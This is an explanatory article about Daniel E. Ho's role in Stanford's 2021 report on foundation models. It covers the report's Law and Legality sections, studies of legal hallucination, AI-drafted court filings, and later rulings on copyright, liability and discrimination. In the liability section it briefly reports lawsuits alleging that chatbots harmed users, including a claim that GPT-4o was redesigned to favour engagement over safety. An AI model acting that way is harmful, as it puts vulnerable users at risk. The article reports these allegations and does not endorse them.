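# Daniel E. Ho's contribution to "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models"

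## What was the 2021 report, and which parts did Ho help write?

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, is a book-length report on a class of AI systems that had spread quickly through the field since 2018. More than 100 researchers at Stanford University wrote the report and introduced the term "foundation model" in it. They published it in August 2021, at the launch of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Daniel E. Ho, a professor of law and political science who had studied how government agencies use AI, was one of the researchers. He is credited on section 3.2 (Law), about what foundation models could do in legal work, and section 5.4 (Legality), about how US law applies to training and using them.

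"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" defines a foundation model as any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The training usually works by self-supervision, in which the exercises come from the raw data itself. BERT, a language model that Google built in 2018, learned by guessing words that had been removed from sentences. Nobody has to label the data, so developers can use as much text as they can collect. The trained model still needs adaptation before it is much use. Developers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task, or give it a prompt that describes the task in ordinary language. The report's other examples were OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 and CLIP, a model that handles both images and text.

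Bommasani and colleagues explain that foundation models are based on neural networks and self-supervised learning, both of which had existed for decades. The scale was new, made possible by faster chips, far more data, and a network design called the Transformer that could exploit those chips. They place the turning point around BERT. Self-supervised language modelling was one specialty among many in language research before 2019, but afterwards nearly everyone in the field built on it.

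### Emergence and homogenization

Most of the report's argument depends on two ideas. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training without anyone building it in. Homogenization means that more and more systems share the same parts.

The report traces emergence and homogenization through thirty years of AI. With the machine learning of the 1990s, programmers stopped writing out how to do a task and used a general algorithm that learned it from examples. With deep learning, from about 2010, systems also learned which features to look for in their data, and the same network designs served many purposes. With foundation models, whole abilities emerged from training, and different applications shared the trained model itself. The report's example of emergence is GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, compared with 1.5 billion in its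 predecessor GPT-2. At that size it could take on a new task from a prompt alone. OpenAI had not specifically trained it to do so, and according to the report, nobody had anticipated it. The example of homogenization is language research, where almost every leading system of 2021 was adapted from BERT or one of a few similar models.

The authors worry about the combination. If a thousand products are built on one model, a flaw in that model can turn up in all of them. And because nobody designed the model's abilities piece by piece, its developer cannot easily tell where the flaws are. But a repair or improvement to the model can also reach everything built on it.

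In the section on the ethics of scale (5.6), the authors consider how homogenization affects people as well as systems. If a lender, an employer and a benefits office all use the same model with little adaptation, all three may wrongly refuse the same person, whereas separate systems would probably have made different mistakes. This was a hypothesis in 2021, and the authors called for research on how far similar training data leads to uniform failures.

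They also split the life of a model into five stages: data creation, data selection, training, adaptation and deployment. A different organisation may handle each stage, so the answer to a question such as whether a foundation model is ethical depends on the stage. This also matters for law, because the developer that trains a model may have no contact with the person a deployer's product harms.

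### Who wrote what

The report grew out of an informal group that formed at Stanford in March 2021. From the start, the group included both AI researchers and people who wanted to apply the models in fields such as law and healthcare. Percy Liang, a computer scientist, conceived the report's framing and structure. He and Rishi Bommasani led the writing, but separate teams did most of it. The 26 sections fall into four parts: six on capabilities, three on applications (healthcare, law and education), eleven on technology and six on society. Much of the text surveys existing research.

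Each section opens with the names of its own authors. These are the lines for the two legal sections and for the others whose subjects come closest to Ho's:

| Section | Named authors (surnames), in the printed order |
|---|---|
| 3.2 Law | Henderson, Zheng, Hong, Guha, Krass, Nyarko, Ho |
| 4.6 Data | Orr, Arora, Goel, Narayan, Zhang, Ré |
| 5.1 Inequity and fairness | Bommasani, Khani, Durmus, Ladhak, Jurafsky |
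| 5.2 Misuse | Bosselut, Grossman, Newman |
| 5.3 Environment | Henderson, Gillespie, Jurafsky |
| 5.4 Legality | Guha, Henderson, Zheng, Krass, Ho |
| 5.5 Economics | Munyikwa, Lee, Brynjolfsson |
| 5.6 Ethics of scale | Creel, Card, Wang, Levent, Tamkin, Thomas, Gillespie, Bommasani, Reich |

The same five people wrote the Legality section and, with Jenny Hong and Julian Nyarko, the Law section. Ho is listed last on both. In computer science the last author is often the senior researcher, and Christopher Ré, Erik Brynjolfsson and Rob Reich, all Stanford professors, are listed last on their own sections. But Bommasani and colleagues don't say how they ordered the names, and the order doesn't show who drafted which paragraph.

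Ho's absence from other sections matters because several of them deal with legal questions. Ho is not credited on the data section, which covers licences and consent, or on the ethics section, which includes a call for binding legal standards where adapted models affect hiring, lending, medical diagnosis or government services. Ho's name on the cover is not enough reason to attribute the report's views on concentrated power or labour markets to Ho.

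According to the introduction, discussions ran across sections, so more people generally contributed to a section than are named on it. Ho could therefore have influenced other sections in conversation. Also according to the introduction, not every author holds every view in the report, so being an author of the whole report is weak evidence of agreement with any one part.

### Ho's earlier work on AI in government

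In October 2021, Ho held chairs in law and political science at Stanford, directed the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), and was an associate director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), to which CRFM belongs, according to the white paper *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021). Ho has a doctorate from Harvard and a law degree from Yale. Ho's later government posts, listed in Stanford Law School's biography *Daniel E. Ho*, include a seat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, and a period as Senior Advisor on Responsible AI at the US Department of Labor.

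*Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a survey of AI in the US federal government, best explains why Ho was among the 2021 report's authors. The team carried out the survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. Ho's fellow lead authors were David Freeman Engstrom of Stanford, Catherine Sharkey of New York University and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court.

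The team began with an official list of roughly 300 agencies and dropped military and intelligence bodies and agencies with fewer than 400 employees, leaving 142. Between January and August 2019, they searched the web agency by agency and consulted congressional testimony, press releases and other public records. They defined a "use case" as any instance in which an agency had deployed, or considered deploying, machine learning for a core function, and they excluded pure research. Seven case studies, which drew on interviews with officials, added detail that the public documents lacked.

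The team found 157 use cases at 64 agencies, or 45% of the agencies it examined. The 45% includes agencies that were only planning or piloting a tool. About 7% of the agencies accounted for 70% of the cases. Computer scientists on the team rated just 12% of the cases as highly sophisticated, though many had too little public documentation for a firm judgement. Agencies' own staff, not contractors, developed 53% of the cases, and Engstrom and colleagues took this as a reason to build up expertise inside government. They also proposed that agencies test any such tool by having humans decide a random sample of cases and comparing the results with the tool's.

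Ho's share of the work is easier to identify here than in the 2021 report. According to the chapter credits, Ho wrote the chapter on bias and discrimination alone and co-wrote the survey and four case studies, on border protection, disability benefits, patents and public comments. Peter Henderson, listed first on the Law section a year and a half later, contributed to the border chapter, so at least two of the legal authors had worked together before the foundation model group existed.

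The Law section cites the 2020 study for the range of government uses and for the idea that software could flag mistakes in a draft decision. The ethics section cites it for a "dramatic expansion" of automated decision-making in government and industry. The study is weak support for that claim because it covers federal agencies at a single point in time, with no earlier count for comparison. It also doesn't measure government use of foundation models, because the searches ended in August 2019, when such models had only begun to spread.

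### The dispute over the name

Axios' *AI's shaky foundations* (2021) presented the report as a warning about powerful systems that nobody understood well, but many AI researchers saw it as closer to an advertisement. The disagreement became public at Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Foundation Models* on 23 and 24 August 2021, where speakers objected to the new name, according to Tech Brew (2021).

One of them was Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, who called the models "castles in the air". Malik (2021), in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, later made a narrower complaint than that phrase suggests. Malik liked the method of training a large general model and then fine-tuning it, and had helped pioneer a version of it for images. Malik's argument, which does not concern law, was against the suggestion that language models could be the foundation of AI research as a whole.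 Malik holds that intelligence also depends on perceiving and acting in a physical world, and wanted universities to back many approaches at once. Malik conceded that this reading of the name "foundation models" was perhaps stronger than intended.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a broader attack in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021). They argued that a foundation has to be reliable, as an operating system is for the programs that run on it, and that these models were not. In one of their tests, GPT-3 was given a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice, and it continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die. They found the name misleading and much of the reasoning wishful. They also accused the Stanford authors of neglecting older methods, overlooking how modest the models' practical effect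 had been, and drawing attention away from other research. Some of their evidence is now out of date. They said that foundation models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to use a database, but current models routinely use outside tools for both.

Marcus and Davis do briefly criticize one of Ho's sections. As an example of an unjustified assumption, they quote the end of the Law section, which places legal briefing and reasoning beyond the models of 2021 but "within the future realm of possibilities". The criticism is partly fair. The section spends several pages on what the models could not do, including a contract question that GPT-3 gets wrong, and it names lines of research that might help, but it does not argue that these would be enough.

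The Law section describes an experiment in which experts wrote tax rules as a logic program that got every answer right, while BERT could not reliably apply the same rules. Marcus and Davis are therefore wrong about this section when they also complain that the report has nothing on how existing knowledge of a field could help build systems for it.

CRFM posted the critics' essays on its website alongside a reply. Bommasani and Liang (2021), in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, explain that the centre first considered existing terms, but "language model" was too narrow because the same methods worked on images and proteins, and "pretrained model" suggested that everything important happened after the first round of training. After weeks of debate and a tournament among candidates such as "base model" and "platform model", the members settled on "foundation model", though it was not everyone's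 favourite. They wanted the name to convey that such a model is unfinished and that others will build on it. They chose "foundation" over "foundational" because a foundation can be shaky, and they said they were not claiming that these models were the foundation of AI. They replied to Malik that some foundation models already learned from images and video as well as text.

In their reply, Bommasani and Liang do not defend the forecast about legal reasoning. They thank sixteen colleagues for comments on the reply, and neither Ho nor any other author of the legal sections is among them. The term "foundation model" caught on in Washington, and by 2024 the US AI Safety Institute was drafting guidelines for "dual-use foundation models". Stanford HAI's profile *Daniel E. Ho* lists a September 2024 response to that draft by Ho, Bommasani, Liang and two others.

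## What did the report say AI could do for legal work, and what have later tests shown?

In 2021 the United States had more than 1.3 million lawyers, and legal services brought in over $300 billion a year. Yet about 86% of low-income Americans with civil legal problems reported that they got inadequate legal help or none. "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" opened its Law section with this gap. The main hope it described for foundation models was access to justice, meaning that people could get legal help and have their claims heard, whatever their means. It described a similar problem in criminal law, where the state provides lawyers for defendants who can't pay. In 2007, 73% of county public defender offices had more cases per lawyer than the recommended maximum.

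The authors discussed only US law, which they knew best. They also said early on that the models of 2021 might not be ready for the most pressing legal problems, partly because the legal system expects decisions to be transparent and explained.

### From first advice to judgment

Most of the report's proposed uses follow the course of a civil lawsuit. Before a person hires a lawyer, a model could read their account of the problem, pick out the legal issues and suggest what kind of lawyer to look for. The lawyer could use a model to review contracts, search patents or translate documents. Once the suit begins, models could find relevant cases, draft arguments and look for weak points in a brief, the written argument each side gives the judge.

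The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Law firms had used simple machine learning to find these documents for most of a decade, but lawyers first had to label many of them as relevant or not. The authors thought a foundation model might need only a few labels, or none. They also suggested that models could predict a judge's questions and later flag obvious mistakes in the judge's draft opinion.

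Neal Katyal, a former Acting Solicitor General, used an AI system to prepare for a Supreme Court argument in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. According to Lawfare, Katyal said the system predicted several lines of questioning, and one question from Justice Amy Coney Barrett almost word for word. This is one lawyer's account of one case, and it doesn't include how many predicted questions never came up.

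The report was more cautious about criminal law. Officials might want a model to score a defendant's risk from a description of the offence, to guide decisions on charging or parole. The report warned that such scores could be biased, especially when they depend on language. It saw more promise in tools that save time for overworked defenders and tools that check the justice system itself. Researchers had already used language models to look for anomalous outcomes in parole hearings, and had removed clues to a suspect's race from police reports before prosecutors decided on charges. The report also predicted that models would help government agencies with public comments on proposed rules, patent applications, requests for official records and the many individual claims they decide.

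"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" gives two reasons to think that foundation models would suit law better than earlier software. First, earlier systems needed thousands of labelled examples. In law, often only attorneys can write the labels, at hundreds of dollars an hour, and some of the data is too sensitive to pool. A model that can learn a task from a few examples avoids much of that expense. Second, a legal decision depends on context at several scales: the whole history of past decisions, the part that is still good law, and the details of the case at hand. A model trained on broad data might learn the general context once and then adapt to the particular case.

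### The brief and the Toyota Corolla

To show what was still missing, the authors asked what a model would need in order to write a legal brief. One of them made up an extract about Sonia, a minor who had waived her Miranda rights (to stay silent and to have a lawyer) during a police interrogation.

The extract starts by claiming that Sonia did not understand what she was giving up. It then adapts the wording of a rule from a 2010 California case to suit the argument. Under that rule, a minor must be able to understand the warnings and the consequences of waiving the rights. The extract notes that the minor in that case had shown no sign of confusion, then applies the rule to Sonia by quoting her interrogation, in which she seems to believe that cooperating means going home.

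To write even this short passage, the model has to read long documents. A main brief to the Supreme Court can have 15,000 words, and a trial record can be far longer. The model has to find the right cases and know which ones later courts have overruled. It also has to build a persuasive argument from the cases and work out how the rule applies to new facts. It must not make anything up, because a court can sanction the lawyer for false statements.

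The report's evidence suggested that foundation models were particularly weak at applying rules. BERT could not apply the tax rules in an experiment by Holzenberger and colleagues (2020), even after extra training on legal text. The rules were detailed but definite. For example, one replaces $600 with $750 for a taxpayer who is unmarried and not a surviving spouse.

The authors found the same weakness when they tested GPT-3 on liquidated damages, a sum set in a contract that a party must pay for breaking it. GPT-3 correctly answered that courts generally enforce such clauses unless the sum is exorbitant or unconscionable. The authors then described a contract for the sale of a Toyota Corolla that required the seller to pay $1 million for failing to deliver on time. GPT-3's answer awarded the buyer the full $1 million, on the grounds that the buyer had lost that much because the car had not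 arrived. Finally, the authors included the legal rule in the question and described the sum as exorbitant. The answer again awarded the money, this time on the grounds that the amount was not exorbitant because the parties had agreed on it.

The failure was clear, but the test was a single exchange with one model, and the result is now out of date. In 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. In July 2025, Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan said that Anthropic's Claude had done "an exceptional job" on a very difficult question about the Confrontation Clause, which gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. The report's forecast that legal reasoning was within reach, which Marcus and Davis had singled out for criticism, has held up well.

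### What legal benchmarks can measure

Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) argued in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* that a high exam score is weak evidence that a model can do a lawyer's job. Henderson had also helped write the report's Law section. They worried that a model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. They couldn't check this for the bar exam because OpenAI kept its training data private, but they pointed to a programming test on which GPT-4 solved most problems published before its training data ended and failed on later ones. They also argued that the bar exam puts too much weight on knowledge of legal subjects, which language models are good at, and too little on practical skills.

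They argued more broadly that the most important legal tasks are also the hardest to evaluate. Lawyers can check a tool that sorts requests for help into areas of law by labeling the same requests themselves and comparing the results. A court filing has no single correct answer to compare against, because good lawyers disagree about strategy. Kapoor and colleagues therefore expected people to be most overoptimistic about the uses that would change the profession most. Models have improved greatly since they wrote this in February 2024, but that does not make filings easier to grade.

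The Law section called for larger and harder legal tests, and several of its contributors worked on such tests. CaseHOLD (2021), by Zheng, Ho and colleagues, asks a model to choose the correct statement of what a cited case decided. The Law section drew on this work for its finding that extra training on legal text helps most when the text is close to the task and labelled examples are few. Henderson and colleagues released Pile of Law (2022), an open collection of 256 gigabytes of legal data. This partly addressed the section's concern that the biggest law firms might hold the best data and gain even more power from it.

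Lawyers and AI researchers wrote a wide range of legal reasoning tasks for LegalBench (2023). Kapoor and colleagues welcomed the lawyers' involvement but noted that such benchmarks use a fixed set of prompts, whereas members of the public word their questions in many different ways. Merely reordering the examples in a prompt can change a model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without lawyers often describe their case in everyday terms or start from a popular misconception, which a model may accept and build its answer on. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a model would serve the people the Law section was most meant to help.

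### Invented cases

The section's most accurate prediction has been its warning about made-up facts. Lawyers use the term hallucination when a model produces a false statement about the law or the facts, such as by inventing a case or citing a real one for a point it doesn't support. Ho worked on two of the main attempts to measure hallucination.

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Ho and colleagues asked general-purpose models questions about federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* reports that GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Meta's Llama 2 88%. In one task, the models had to give the main holding of a case from its citation and year. The team looked for errors in this task by comparing two answers from the same model instead of looking up the case, so a model that repeated a mistake could pass. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson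 checked 300 of these answers by hand and could confirm only 42 as free of hallucination. They chose the answers to test citation checkers, so this is not an estimate of how often models err.

Legal research companies hoped to solve the problem with retrieval, which the Law section had also called for. Their tools search a database of real legal documents, and a model then writes an answer from the results. Magesh, Ho and colleagues tested such tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (first released in May 2024, published in a journal in 2025). Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, objected that the first version tested its Practical Law assistant instead of the Westlaw tool built for researching cases, and the team then tested that tool too. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the legal tools did better than GPT-4, which gave incorrect information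 43% of the time, but still gave incorrect information 17% to 34% of the time. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts the upper figure at 33%.

Those results are for models that are now old. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025. They checked more than 8,000 citations in legal databases and counted one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or had a different name. The rate fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. These figures can't be compared directly with Ho's because they leave out real cases that a model has misdescribed, and they don't cover the models of 2026. But they show that a newer model is not always safer. The newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take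 longer to check.

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could catch errors in 1,300 short texts, most of them excerpts from real appeal briefs, after adding errors to half of them. GPT-5, equipped with search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, was only 55%. Together, these figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. It did worst on incorrect page references, catching about half. It also found several citation errors in briefs written before language models existed, so human lawyers miss errors too.

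False citations have spread through the courts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of cases in which courts have dealt with AI hallucinations. It had more than 1,200 cases by early April 2026, about 800 of them in the United States, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). The count passed 1,600 in June. By October, one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Of the 1,345 incidents that Cheong and colleagues found in a tracker in April, 803 involved people representing themselves, 509 attorneys and 16 judges.

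Courts have since imposed the sanctions that the Law section warned of. In March 2026 a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, which OPB describes as a possible record. Counts of such cases cannot show whether lawyers and litigants are becoming more careless, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI and judges don't catch every mistake.

### Who is using AI in court?

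RegLab and HAI tried to fill part of that gap in November 2026 with a study of complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, in four state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* explains that ordinary AI detectors don't work well on complaints because legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases, which leaves detectors fewer clues. One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings.

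The researchers calibrated the detectors using control documents and filings they knew to be AI-written, which came from Charlotin's database of cases where judges had caught invented citations. They then estimated how many new complaints looked more like the hallucinated filings than like documents from before ChatGPT. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the share in Santa Clara rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third in 2026, and that San Francisco's share also passed a third this year. Both counties' figures exclude debt collection cases.

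The rise was steepest among people without lawyers. In Santa Clara, signs of AI appeared in 19% of their complaints in 2024 and 72% in 2026, when about a third of attorneys' complaints showed such signs, according to a local report, Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026).

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* says that detectors disproportionately flag the writing of non-native English speakers, who may be common among people without lawyers, so such figures may be too high. But non-native speakers were also filing complaints in 2022, when the Stanford method found almost no AI writing, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the increase.

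More people are also representing themselves in federal court. *Pro Se Automation*, which draws on about 4.6 million civil cases, puts the share of non-prisoner cases filed without a lawyer at 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-run level of about 11%. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but timing alone can't prove that they caused the rise.

It's less clear whether these people are better off. Ho told reporters that AI could improve complaints by people who would otherwise have little access to legal knowledge. He also worried about arguments that cite only real cases but still don't deserve a court's trust. According to Focal News, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at HAI who did not work on the study, noted that the use of AI doesn't show whether a document is good, and that litigants may find AI helps them write but not win.

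### Will cheaper drafting bring more justice?

Even if AI makes legal work cheaper, people may not pay less for legal help. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that the main obstacles lie in the legal system. One is the ban on practising law without a licence. More than 70% of people sued over debts lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York has a tick-box form for responding, but one of the defences it lists is "laches", which means unreasonable delay by the other side. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form and asked a court to confirm that this was legal. It won at first, but an appeals court threw out the ruling. Organizations that offer legal chatbots face similar uncertainty.

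A second obstacle is that if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write more and better documents, both may do more work to reach the same result. Curl and colleagues' main example is discovery, where the Law section expected savings. Computers made documents easier to search but also created far more of them, and lawyers could demand or hand over huge quantities to wear down the other side. Large companies' average litigation costs in major cases rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Those figures cover more than discovery, and Curl and colleagues admit that evidence on how digitization affected costs is limited. Finally, judges still have to read what the parties file. If they receive much more, they will take longer or pass more work to assistants.

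The argument about opponents is strongest for companies that already have good lawyers. Someone who would otherwise lose a debt case by default could gain a lot from basic help, even if the other side also uses AI.

Public defenders, another group the Law section said AI could help, have been slow to adopt it. Cheong and colleagues interviewed 17 people with experience of public defence between March 2025 and March 2026, and 59% had never used AI for work. The main reasons interviewees gave were cost, office rules, the risk of exposing confidential information, and the poor quality of the tools. One lawyer who took on public defence cases could not afford a Westlaw subscription. The interviewees saw most promise in sorting through evidence, such as large volumes of digital records, and least in courtroom work and defence strategy. The sample is too small to give a national rate of use, but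 the interviews show practical barriers that a better model would not remove.

Ho now gives this problem more weight than the Law section did. In July 2026, he and three Stanford colleagues wrote that AI might deepen the access-to-justice crisis if prosecutors have legal AI and defenders do not. They cited a case in which defence lawyers accused a district attorney's office of using AI-written filings full of hallucinations to keep people in jail, while the public defender's office had no such tools. In 2021, Ho and his co-authors had expected both sides to use the same tools and did not discuss what would happen if only one side could get them.

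Defenders and courts also have little public information to help them choose a tool. In *There Is No Free Benchmark* (2026), Guha and colleagues argue that legal AI companies publish too little about how their products work, what data they use and how well they perform. One major New York law firm tested an AI tool for a year and a half, and the only measure it could come up with was how much its lawyers liked using it. Guha and colleagues want more public tests but warn that companies could take control of a benchmark or weaken it if nobody plans who will run it and with what resources.

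## What legal questions did the report raise, and how have they been answered since?

The Legality section of "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" is a few pages long and consists mostly of open questions. Ho and his four coauthors sorted them into three groups: what developers may do to train a model, who is liable for its output, and whether the law protects that output. They also said that the law should not be the only test of a model, partly because legal remedies often come after the harm.

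Most of these questions have now reached US courts, but many of the answers come from trial judges, whose rulings don't bind other judges, or from settlements, which don't change the law.

### Scraping, copyright and privacy

Developers get much of their training data by scraping, or automatically copying web pages. The authors asked whether this might breach the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law that makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Courts were divided, and a strict reading of the law would have left developers with a narrower range of data.

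The report cited *Van Buren v. United States*, which the Supreme Court had decided two months earlier. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The court held that this was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. In 2022 a federal appeals court applied the ruling to scraping in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, concluding that collecting profiles anyone can see without a password probably doesn't violate the Act. hiQ still lost, because a trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Contract claims have become more promising for websites. When Reddit sued Anthropic over scraped posts in June 2025, it claimed breach of contract and did not rely on the Act.

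The authors expected the copyright questions to depend heavily on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied and the effect on its market. Some scholars thought the main issue would be whether training is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new, has a different purpose and does not substitute for the original.

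The authors discussed copying during training but not the copying that happens when a model reproduces a work for a user. Peter Henderson, one of the five, addressed the second kind two years later with a team that did not include Ho. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson, Li et al., 2023) argues that training is probably fair use when the model doesn't generate content, as with a search engine. For models that write or draw, Henderson and colleagues thought much would depend on how closely the outputs resemble the originals and whether they compete with them. In their tests, models rarely reproduced long passages from randomly chosen books. But ChatGPT reproduced all of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, and GPT-4 reproduced the first three and a half chapters of a Harry Potter novel with some letters changed to digits. They wanted developers to build better safeguards against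 this and suggested that the law could protect those who did.

Three rulings in 2025 tested the fair use doctrine. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the defence from a company that had used Westlaw's summaries of legal points to build a competing research tool. The tool did not generate text, so the ruling is a weak guide to cases about chatbots.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". The writers who sued had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. Alsup also ruled that Anthropic could scan books it had bought but could not keep a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle the piracy claims.

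Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but only because the writers had offered too little evidence that Meta's models hurt sales of their books. Chhabria thought that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing books even if it doesn't copy the originals. Alsup had dismissed that argument, likening it to a complaint that teaching children to write well would create more competition for authors.

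The scholars cited in the Legality section were right that transformation would be important. Under Chhabria's reasoning, though, a developer could prevail on transformation and still lose because of the effect on the market. Ho and three Stanford colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the legality of training had been "fiercely contested".

The report's last concern about training was privacy, and it cited an Illinois law that lets people sue over the improper collection of face scans and other biometric data. In 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement in a case of this kind against Clearview AI, which had built a facial recognition database from online photos. The settlement gave people in the case a claim to 23% of the company.

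The authors also asked whether a legal right to have data deleted would oblige developers to remove it from trained models. Regulators have sometimes gone further and required developers to delete the whole model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Deleting a model that cost millions of dollars to train is drastic, but removing one person's data from it is hard. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), by A. Feder Cooper, Ho and many others, argues that even successful removal doesn't guarantee that a model will stop producing similar information, because the model can generalize from the remaining data.

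### Who is liable for harm?

The authors expected courts to apply tort law, which lets injured people sue those responsible, when models in self-driving cars, power grids or medical tools cause physical harm. They left open how courts would divide liability among users, deployers and developers. In August 2025, a Florida jury faced a similar question in a case over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Autopilot is not a foundation model, but juries could divide fault the same way when one causes harm.

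Many of the lawsuits against developers have instead been about conversations, which the authors did not discuss as a source of physical harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let her argue that the app was a defectively designed product and that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The claim against Google matters more for foundation models because it would let an injured person sue a company that supplied the underlying technology as well as the one that ran the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide either claim.

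Others have brought similar claims. According to Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*, one complaint alleges that OpenAI redesigned GPT-4o to put user engagement ahead of safety. The complaint resembles the lawsuits over social media addiction. In the first of those, a jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, in separate but coordinated cases that also borrow from earlier claims against Meta.

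The second kind of harm was discrimination. A model that sorts people in ways that correlate with race or gender could break civil rights law when it affects hiring, housing or lending. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a company selling software to screen job applicants could be liable as an agent of the employers who used it. If other courts agree, a vendor could be liable even when its customers make the final decision.

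The report also cited an argument by Ho and Alice Xiang, from *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), that discrimination law might block some attempts to make models fairer. Many fairness techniques use race directly, for example by giving each group its own cut-off score so that a model makes mistakes about all groups at similar rates. Ho and Xiang thought courts would probably treat this as affirmative action. Such techniques use fixed numerical weights for race, which the Supreme Court had rejected in university admissions cases even when the purpose was to help a disadvantaged group. The Court had required individual consideration instead.

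Ho and Xiang found a possible legal basis for fairness adjustments in cases about government contracts. Courts in those cases had allowed numerical remedies based on race if a public body could show that it had contributed to past discrimination. Courts might uphold a fairness adjustment on the same basis if it matched the discrimination for which the body was responsible. This would require evidence of what had caused a disparity, which most fairness techniques don't involve looking for.

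The warning has held up better than the solution. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A month later, a federal judge in Tennessee stopped a contracting programme from presuming that members of certain minority groups were disadvantaged. But Alexandra Chouldechova and Daniel Hemel argued in 2026, in a journal issue that Ho helped edit, that the Supreme Court's ruling may still permit some awareness of race. They distinguished between a model that uses race as an input and a developer who considers race when designing a model that doesn't use it. Ho and Xiang's argument is strongest against models that use race as an input.

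"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" predicted that people would also object to the government's own use of models, on the grounds that they had lost a benefit or their liberty without a fair procedure, or that an agency had acted arbitrarily or without enough openness. The White House has addressed some of these concerns through memos to agencies. A 2024 memo required agencies to test and monitor AI that affects people's rights or safety, and its 2025 replacement kept similar duties for "high-impact" uses. Such memos are easier to change than a statute or a constitutional ruling, and agencies can waive some of the requirements.

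### Speech, ownership and two omissions

The last group of questions was about legal protection for models' output. If that output counts as speech under the First Amendment, governments will find it harder to regulate. Character Technologies raised this defence in *Garcia*, and Judge Conway was not prepared to accept it at that early stage. In August 2025 another federal judge struck down a California law on deceptive AI-altered election material for violating the First Amendment. That case was about people who make and share such material, so it doesn't establish that a model has speech rights.

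The report stated that US copyright law does not recognize computer programs as authors. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about an image whose owner had named an AI system as its sole author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The harder question is how much a person must contribute to own the copyright. The US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that prompts alone are generally not enough, but that people can own what they add, change or creatively arrange.

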